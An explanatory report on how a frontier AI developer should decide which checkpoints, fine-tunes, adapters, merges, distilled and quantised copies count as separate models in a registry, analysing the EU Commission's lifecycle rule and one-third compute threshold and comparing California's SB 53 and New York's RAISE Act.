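# Which checkpoints and derivatives of a frontier model count as distinct models for tracking

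## The files a frontier model produces and the purpose of a registry

A frontier model is a very large neural network, usually a language model, at or near the limit of what developers can currently build. It stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and the developer keeps in files. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions in academic papers, laws and technical standards, and proposes that "model" should mean the trained parameters plus their architecture, which specifies how to compute with them.

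By that definition, a frontier developer holds far more than one model. It saves copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, then trains some of them further for particular jobs and compresses others so that they cost less to run. A derivative is any model made from another model's weights or outputs. To track them all, the developer needs a registry, an internal record of the models it holds, where each came from and what tests it has had. The developer must then decide which files get their own entry and which can share one.

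### From pre-training to release

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron. In pre-training, Heron learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly. The software periodically saves a pre-training checkpoint so that the company does not lose the whole run in a crash. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training software whose checkpoints hold the weights at full precision, two more arrays of equal size that the optimiser needs in order to resume, and small records such as the position in the training data, so only about a third of each checkpoint is weights.

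Real training runs branch more than this suggests. The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the 32-billion-parameter version. The team pre-trained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens, then ran "mid-training" twice in parallel, each time on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. They merged the two results, then trained the merged model on another 100 billion tokens so that it could handle long documents.

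The usual measure of such work is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 counts the operations per weight and per token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how the weights should change takes about four more. For the pre-training of Olmo 3 32B, this gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One mid-training run adds about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2 percent of that. For a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the weights, the formula should use the number of parameters active per token. The formula leaves out some of the computation for long inputs, so it gives a slightly low figure for the long-document stage. The formula matters to a registry partly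 because the EU guidelines use a one-third compute threshold to judge modifications by outside parties.

After pre-training, Heron can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training improves it using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. Each stage changes the weights and produces post-training checkpoints. Many of these are not developed further. The Olmo team, for example, ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings. The team also trained three kinds of model from its base models: Think, which reasons at length before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which is made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

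The company will probably make a helpful-only version of Heron, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Testers use it to learn what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions such a version, along with "snapshots" (Anthropic's word for checkpoints) taken during training. A helpful-only version has different weights from the released model, though the two share most of their training.

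The company can make a specialised fine-tune by training Heron's weights further on narrower material, such as legal documents or its own code. This training may change all of the weights or only some.

An adapter does a similar job at much lower cost. The company freezes Heron's weights and trains a small extra set, most often by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and the serving software loads the two together. The base file stays bit-for-bit identical, but the combination behaves differently. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) warn in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that loading an adapter onto any version of the base other than the one it was trained for gives undefined behaviour. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and is no use alone.

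To make a distilled model, the company trains a student, usually a smaller network, to imitate Heron's outputs or internal values. This does not change Heron's weights, and the student need not contain any of them.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models into a new set, most simply by averaging, with no further training. Corresponding weights have to be matched first. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model whose development included averaging two checkpoints from one lineage. Because the two checkpoints could store equivalent weights in different layouts, the merging software matched the arrays before averaging and aborted if the match was weak or ambiguous.

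The last type is the quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for instance 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. This changes the stored values, mostly by a little. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a quantised copy tends to keep the original's name even though its numerical behaviour is different. Pruning, which deletes some weights, and unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge, also change the weights but are less common. Merging and quantising use almost no training compute, so the company cannot rely on compute figures alone to detect the new files they produce.

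### Changes around the model

Many other things affect Heron's behaviour without changing its weights. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorts alterations by whether they change the model. Saving the file in another format cannot change behaviour, and neither can using different chips if the outputs stay the same. Better prompts, access to tools and a different method of sampling (picking each next token from the model's probabilities) may raise performance on some tasks, but they don't change the model. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction, because a system prompt, a document database or a temperature setting contains no trained parameters. Filters are harder to categorise because the classifier that blocks dangerous requests may itself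 be a trained network.

Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity; Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. The November release is also split this way, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The safeguards can change a test score. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) used Anthropic's own table to put the gap between the 5.1 products at 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

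Deployment settings can also change how dangerous access to a model is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on Anthropic's models, a flag meant for internal use disabled logging and the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A registry that listed only weight files would not have shown the problem, because the fault was in a setting. A model's entry therefore needs to link to each place where the model runs and to the safeguards there.

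### What a registry is for

Registry software leaves its users to decide what to list. In Determined AI's *Organizing Models in the Model Registry*, a guide to one such tool, a "model" is a name with numbered versions under it, each pointing to one checkpoint. Users can group by task or by architecture, and the versions under one name may even come from different networks. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which covers post-training of models in the Chinese DeepSeek-V4 family, describes keeping separate entries for training runs, weight files, deployments and evaluations, and storing a copy of each record next to the thing it described. Such records make files easier to track, but how many models there are still depends on what the company wants to use the registry for.

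One use of a registry is to show which tests a developer ran on which weights. Anthropic states that its system card results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified, and that it gives outside evaluators different iterations of the model, with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Someone inside the company must be able to match each result to the file that was tested.

To protect a model's weights, a developer must first know where the copies are. A thief who steals the helpful-only version has no trained refusals to get around, and a quantised copy is smaller, so it takes less time to transfer. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report assesses this kind of security together with the properties of the models.

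The company also has to control which of its staff can use which models, and a list of released products is inadequate for this because it omits unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic has an internal "Model 2" that appears to be stronger than Mythos and that it does not plan to release. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also has a Model 1, which is broadly similar to Mythos 5 and not due for wide use even inside the company.

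Investigators work backwards from a bad output to whatever produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a service whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its operators re-indexed its documents, tightened a filter and edited the system prompt. Nothing crashes, and the dashboards show no problem. Unless the team recorded which versions were used for each request, it has no good way to tell which change was responsible. An unannounced swap of one checkpoint for another would be just as hard to find.

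Some legal duties also apply to individual models, so a company has to know when it has a new one. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a provider that has met its obligations for one model and starts developing another version from it. They ask which changes would make the new version a distinct model with its own obligations, and conclude that there is no objective place to draw the line.

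### Four meanings of "same model"

Two people can agree on every fact about two files and still disagree about whether the files count as the same model.

Two checkpoint labels may refer to the same file. Comparing the labels can't settle this, but comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, can. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the default download of the OLMo 2 13B base model has the same hash as two files with different labels, one from pre-training and one from mid-training. The default 1B file, by contrast, does not match the final mid-training checkpoint that the documentation points to. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) also found that the 1B file differed from the end of pre-training and from three mid-training endpoints, and its experiments loaded every model by its exact path. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026),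 an automatic hash check caught files of Pythia-2.8B, a public research model, that were copies of a sister model's files under another label. The file sizes looked right, and the files loaded without error.

Or they may mean the same lineage, which is descent from the same weights and data. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct are related in this way. A hash authenticates a file but doesn't show how it was made. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines end in different weights, so nobody can check a claimed origin by repeating the training. The company therefore has to record lineage during development. Lineage soon becomes hard to trace afterwards. In the survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36.0 percent of people who publish models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and 24.2 percent of those who use them, named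 long chains of fine-tuning, merging and compression as an obstacle to tracing.

Matching behaviour is a looser test than matching hashes. A carefully quantised copy may answer nearly every question as the original does, but its hash will differ. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat how similar the behaviour must be as a policy choice, which measurement can inform but not settle.

Finally, two models can count as the same if they pose the same risk. Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the chemical and biological protections it had chosen for Claude Opus 5, and treated it as belonging to the same capability class, CB-1, which covers models that can give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. Sonnet and Opus are different models in every other sense, but they can share a registry entry for the purpose of deciding on those protections.

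| Use of the registry | What the company needs to know | Sense of "same model" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing what it has tested | Do these results apply to these weights? | Same file, or same behaviour if results are to carry over |
| Protecting weights | Where are the copies, and what could a thief do with each? | Same file to find them, same risk to set the protection |
| Controlling staff access | Who may use this version? | Same risk |
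| Tracing incidents | Which weights produced this output, and what else descends from them? | Same file, then same lineage |
| Meeting legal duties | Does this version bring new obligations? | Depends on the law; under the EU guidelines, largely lineage for the developer's own later work |

A registry built around one row of this table will serve the others badly, and it can go wrong in two ways. If entries are too broad, an entry can hide a dangerous variant. On Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the targets were simulated people. Even so, a single entry reading "Mythos 5.1, tested, approved" would make it easy for staff to treat the variant as approved because of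 tests run on other weights.

Entries that are too narrow cause a different problem. If every Heron checkpoint, abandoned learning-rate trial and adapter has its own entry and review, reviewers will start to skim. Hashing and logging all of those files takes little compute, but people have to read the assessments. They can easily miss a helpful-only checkpoint among thousands of similar entries, even if its own entry is correct.

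## How the EU guidelines decide what is a new model

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, called "providers", to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do. Providers of models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

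These duties apply to each model, but the Act has no rule for deciding what counts as a separate model. A recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) mentions that companies may fine-tune models "into new models" but doesn't explain when that happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give the fullest answer, which depends on who does the further training. A developer can keep training its own model indefinitely without creating a new one, but an outsider who trains that model far enough takes on a provider's duties.

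### The developer's own later work

The Commission concedes in paragraph 23 that it is hard to say where one model ends, because providers work iteratively and use techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging. It therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release and however much compute it uses.

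Under the guidelines, nearly all versions of the imaginary Heron legally count as one model, including the checkpoints, the helpful-only version, the legal and coding fine-tunes, the adapters and the quantised copies. A version sold under a different name and at a different price would still be Heron. If the company begins a new large pre-training run, the result is a new model.

The provider must also keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. These assessments must be more thorough at regular intervals and before key decisions. A big post-training update may well need a new risk assessment even though it does not legally create a new model. One legal entry for Heron is therefore enough only if the company can see which version each document and assessment describes.

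The company also has to keep a running total of compute. Suppose it pre-trained a smaller model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total now exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, which probably changes the model's legal class even though it is still the same model. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

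The rule seems to treat developers and third parties differently when they change older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout those models' lifecycle. On its face, this means a developer that post-trains an early-2025 model again and releases the result in 2026 keeps the later deadline. But Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply to a third party that significantly changes one of these models after August 2025.

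### Outsiders who modify a model

The Commission calls an outsider of this kind a downstream modifier, meaning an actor who modifies a general-purpose model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while the weights stay on the developer's machines, which can make it unclear who the modifier is. The Commission says in a footnote that such cases need individual assessment and that control over the weights may be an important factor. Judged by that factor, a fine-tune that a customer orders through Heron's online service could count as the developer's own work.

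The Commission doesn't want every modification to make someone a provider. It borrows from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. For AI models, paragraph 62 turns this into a test of substance: a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Paragraph 63 then offers a number as an indication that this has happened:

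training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

The Commission explains why each duty applies. A modification this large should change the model enough that regulators and businesses building on it need new documentation. It has probably used a lot of data, so the copyright policy and training summary matter again. If the original model carries systemic risk, its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would affect that risk, so the modifier should assess it.

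The threshold is a share of the original compute so that large and small models get equal treatment. The usual approximation for training compute shows why. If an outsider trains all of a model's weights further, the number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens.

The test is then whether the outsider has trained on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. Suppose Heron has 250 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 6.7 trillion tokens. Hardly any fine-tune is that large, and the Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may meet the criterion. It calls the test primarily forward-looking because modifiers may use more compute in future.

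If the original model carries no systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the threshold has lighter duties than the original provider, because the documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

The one-third threshold helps settle who owes the duties when a downstream actor modifies a model. It does not divide a developer's own versions into separate models, because paragraph 23 puts all the developer's later work in one lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, also concludes that the threshold applies only to downstream actors. Clifford Chance observes that even when a downstream actor makes the changes, the Commission appears to avoid expressly calling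 the result a new model.

The European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines makes the mistake easier, because it introduces the threshold by explaining that not every fine-tune should count as creating a new model. A developer that copied "new entry above one third" into its registry rules would be applying a test written for other companies.

### What the April 2025 draft proposed

The misreading also has some basis in an earlier text, which did apply compute thresholds to developers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, ran a consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) divides a company's models into "distinct models" and "model versions". A new large pre-training run would always produce a distinct model, and so would a modification by the same company that used enough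 compute.

The thresholds in that draft were fixed amounts of compute. At the time, the AI Office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose above 10²² FLOP, and the threshold for the ordinary duties was a third of this, about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The threshold for the systemic-risk duties was a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Orrick describes the draft threshold for outsiders as a third of the original model's compute and says it did not change. The draft can be read that way, since it refers to a third of "the training compute threshold for the original model", but the AI Office gives the fixed figures in brackets beside that phrase.

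| Situation | AI Office draft, April 2025 | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer trains its own model further | Distinct model above about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP (ordinary duties) or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (systemic-risk duties) | Same model, whatever the compute |
| Outsider trains the model further | Provider above the same fixed amounts | Provider above a third of the original model's compute; fixed amounts only as a fallback |
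| Outsider's training takes the total past 10²⁵ FLOP | Outsider takes on systemic-risk duties | No separate rule |
| Compute at which a model should count as general-purpose | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Tolerance when estimating compute | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | Overall error of up to 30% |

Under the draft, any substantial fine-tune by a frontier developer would have counted as a separate model and needed its own documentation and training summary. For Heron, with 250 billion parameters, the threshold of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train on about 2.2 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the original data. The threshold for the systemic-risk duties would have been about 2.2 trillion tokens, 11 percent of the original. In July the Commission dropped both thresholds for developers. It kept the fixed amounts for outsiders who can't find out the original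 compute, adjusting the lower one to the new 10²³ figure.

The final July text also leaves a gap that the draft had closed. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model is below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. If an outsider then adds 2.4 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Under the draft, the outsider would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if it could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the systemic risks, because the original model was below the threshold. Under the July text, the outsider would not count as a new provider by the numerical test, because it added compute equal to only 30 percent of the original, which is less than one third. The Commission could still argue that the modification had significantly changed the systemic risk.

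### What counts as training compute

The one-third comparison uses training compute on both sides, and the Commission defines "training compute" in two ways in the annex to the guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute, which should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

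The cumulative figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because a provider may not be able to tell it from other public text. For all other synthetic data, the provider must also count the compute for samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

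A provider that merges models or starts a training run from existing weights must count the compute used to produce the original weights. Without this rule, a company could average two models that each took a great deal of compute to train and report almost no compute for the result.

The guidelines leave out of the compute count the training of a parent model used in distillation, even when the parent is the provider's own, and the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Providers can also ignore evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), research that produces only knowledge for the staff, and calculations repeated to save memory.

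To estimate the total, a provider can use the model's architecture, as in the approximation above, or the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed the run achieved. The Commission's example is a language model trained for 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This method suits an outsider who has the bill for the computing but knows little about the architecture. Operations at low precision count the same as operations at high precision.

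The provider must document its assumptions, and its compute estimate must be, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. That margin is sensible for a single total, but the one-third test divides one estimate by another. If both estimates may be off by 30 percent in opposite directions, a modification reported at 40 percent of the original compute could be anywhere from about 22 to 74 percent. Near the threshold, the estimates alone can't reliably show whether a modification counts as a new model.

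### Four cases

Suppose someone improves Heron with reinforcement learning that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 40 percent of the original compute. If Heron's developer or its contractor does this, the result is still Heron, and the developer updates the documentation and reconsiders the risks. If an independent laboratory does the same work on its own copy of the weights and offers the result in the EU, the Commission would ordinarily treat the laboratory as the provider of the modified model, because the added compute exceeds one third of the original. This would hold even if the laboratory's weights were identical to the developer's improved version. Since Heron carries systemic risk, the Commission would also expect a notification and a risk assessment from the laboratory.

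Which compute counts toward the 40 percent is also debatable. Reinforcement learning uses part of its compute to generate answers for scoring, which the Commission doesn't mention by name. This compute should count under the cumulative definition, because the answers contribute to capabilities and resemble private synthetic data. For a smaller model without systemic risk, the definition covers only compute that directly contributes to weight updates. If half of that 40 percent went to generating answers, an outsider could argue that its modification counts as only 20 percent, well under the threshold.

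An outsider may be unable to know how much compute was used to train the original model. Even if the weights are downloadable, anyone can count the parameters, but the developer may keep the number of training tokens secret. If the outsider can't estimate the compute either, paragraph 64 substitutes a fixed amount, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) otherwise.

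These fallbacks are usually stricter. An outsider who spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP modifying Heron uses only a sixth of its training compute, which is below the one-third threshold if the developer has published the figure. If the developer has kept the figure secret and the outsider can't estimate it, the same work exceeds the fallback. The difference can be much larger for a model below the systemic-risk line. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, one third is 2 × 10²⁴, which is 60 times the fallback. The developer's secrecy therefore puts the people who modify the model at a disadvantage, and they have good reason to ask for the compute figure before they start.

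Suppose a company merges two models by averaging their weights, and each was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The annex requires the company to include the compute used for both, so the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, although each original model was below it.

That sum is right if the two models have nothing in common, but models that merge well usually share a base. Suppose both came from a base that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each then had another 10²⁴ FLOP of its own training. Adding the two totals gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ but counts the base twice. Counting every operation once gives 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission doesn't say which method to use. Counting once seems the better reading, since the Act refers to the computation used for training and the company performed the shared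 part only once. Counting the shared part twice would also give strange results. Olmo 3's reported compute would nearly double because the team split a short stage into two parallel runs and merged them during mid-training.

The lifecycle rule is also unclear for some merges. When a developer merges two descendants of one base, the result belongs to that base's lifecycle, but a merge of models from two separate pre-training runs descends from both, and paragraph 23 gives no way to choose between them. It is similarly unclear how much compute to count when an outsider merges Heron with another model. The outsider has used practically no compute if only the averaging counts as the modification, but may be far over one third if the compute used to train the other model counts too.

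The last case is a student trained on a private teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher is Heron, and the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens of Heron's unpublished text. The student's own training takes 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer doesn't count the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Heron, because Heron is a distillation parent, but it does count the compute used to generate the text. At two operations per parameter per token, generating 2 trillion tokens with Heron takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer kept only one sample in ten, it must count the discarded samples too, which raises the generation compute to about 10²⁵ FLOP.

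The student's cumulative compute is then about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold for presuming systemic risk, and about 98 percent of it comes from running the teacher. If the same text were publicly accessible, the figure would fall to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, even though the student's weights would be the same. The student's provider could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the student lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but would bear the burden of proof.

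It is less certain whether this student is legally a new model. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate, and treats later development by the same provider as part of one lifecycle. But training from scratch on 2 trillion tokens looks very much like a separate large pre-training run, which would start a new lifecycle. A developer would be prudent to give such a student a separate legal record. A shared record is easier to justify when the student starts from a cut-down copy of the teacher's weights and needs only a little further training.

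### Compute as a measure of change

An obvious objection to the one-third threshold is that compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. An outsider might remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, which could make the model much more dangerous if misused. An outsider could also use more than a third of the original compute to train the model on ordinary text similar to what it has already seen, and change it relatively little. Outsiders might also try to stay under the threshold by splitting a large modification into several smaller ones.

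The Commission partly accepts this criticism, calling training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It defends compute mainly because companies can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and data in one number. In the April consultation, the AI Office also argued that benchmarks were still too immature to classify models reliably, and that the many companies that have to check how the rules apply to them need a simple test. The Commission adds that it may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

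The one-third compute threshold is only indicative. Under paragraph 62, the test is whether a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly, and the Commission says that individual assessment will always be necessary. An outsider who greatly changes a model with a small fine-tune might therefore become a provider. But in its FAQ, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It is somewhat unclear which wording the Commission would follow for a small fine-tune that greatly changes a model's risk.

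The Commission shifts the systemic-risk duties to a modifier because the original provider can't foresee the effect of a very large modification. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as a cheap fine-tune that strips out refusals, and cover them in its own risk assessment. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to divide duties between two companies, but it doesn't show that small modifications rarely matter. In April the AI Office assumed, without giving evidence, that no downstream modification had yet significantly changed systemic risk.

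Despite these replies, compute is still not a good measure of whether two files behave alike, and no compute threshold applies to the developer's own files. To find out whether test results from Heron's previous checkpoint also apply to the latest one, the developer has to compare how the two behave, which is the subject of the Joint Research Centre study by Pacchiardi and colleagues.

### Legal force, enforcement and revision

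The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that follows paragraph 23 can expect the Commission to accept its grouping, though a court could later disagree.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code.

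The AI Office quickly began using these powers, sending its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) describes incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement. Draft procedural rules would let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026). If those rules take effect, a developer may have to explain how it grouped its models long after retiring them, so it should keep old registry entries for at least that long.

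There is no sign that the Commission had revised the guidelines by early December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) variously dates them to 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, but both dates look like mistakes. Its summary, including the 10²³ FLOP threshold, matches the 2025 text, and the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, has applied since 27 July 2026. The changes Mayer Brown lists mostly concern high-risk AI systems and their deadlines, and none alters the lifecycle rule or the one-third threshold.

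The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines in response to experience, changes in technology or court rulings. In the April draft, the AI Office said the focus on the large pre-training run was especially likely to change. A developer can prepare by recording the compute, data and parent weights of each training stage separately, even while all the stages share one legal entry. It could then regroup its models under a new rule without reconstructing how it made them.

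## How other laws treat fine-tuned and distilled models

American lawmakers have written several tests for when a modified AI model needs new scrutiny, and none matches the EU's. California and New York add up the compute a developer has put into a model, then let the developer decide when a later version has changed enough to need a new public report. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a large enough fine-tune as a new model, regardless of who made it. New York also had a rule for distilled models but dropped it in 2026.

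### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. This is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the imaginary Heron, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls well short of California's.

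The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also reads the threshold as cumulative. A developer that pre-trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, though neither stage passes the threshold alone.

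Once a base model is over the threshold, compute can't be used to distinguish between its descendants. Suppose Heron's developer trains a larger successor, Heron 2, with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Every fine-tune, adapter variant and quantised copy of Heron 2 has that original run in its history, so all of them are frontier models. Deploying one of them requires a new transparency report if it counts as either a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

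The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. They must comply with those frameworks, so they are bound to follow their own definitions. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so they have no definition to work from. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of "frontier model" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but "substantially modified" is not on the list of terms it must review.

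Many files in a registry will never be "deployed", which means made available to a third party for purposes other than mainly developing or evaluating the model. A checkpoint that stays inside the company therefore doesn't need its own transparency report, nor does a helpful-only version given to outside testers, however differently it behaves.

It is less clear whether a change outside the weights can be a substantial modification. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "system", closely following the wording of the OECD's definition of an AI system. Sun and colleagues quote that definition and describe a system as including interfaces and filters as well as the model. On that reading, a company that removed the biology filters from a deployed model might have substantially modified it without changing its weights. But the compute threshold applies only to training,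 which supports a narrower reading.

The law is also unclear about companies that fine-tune another developer's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights, and another company fine-tunes it with 10²⁵. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the result looks like a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company has. The result might then be a frontier model with no frontier developer. Alternatively, the original run could count toward the second company's compute, which would make that company a frontier developer even though it did less than a tenth of the training. The first reading seems closer to the law's wording.

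### New York's RAISE Act and distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) now has nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm summary. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 10²⁶ threshold, counts later fine-tuning in the same way, and leaves developers to interpret "substantially modified". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the law, and those rules might define the term.

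The amendment also removed a rule on distillation, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. The original law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher had used more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million and the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

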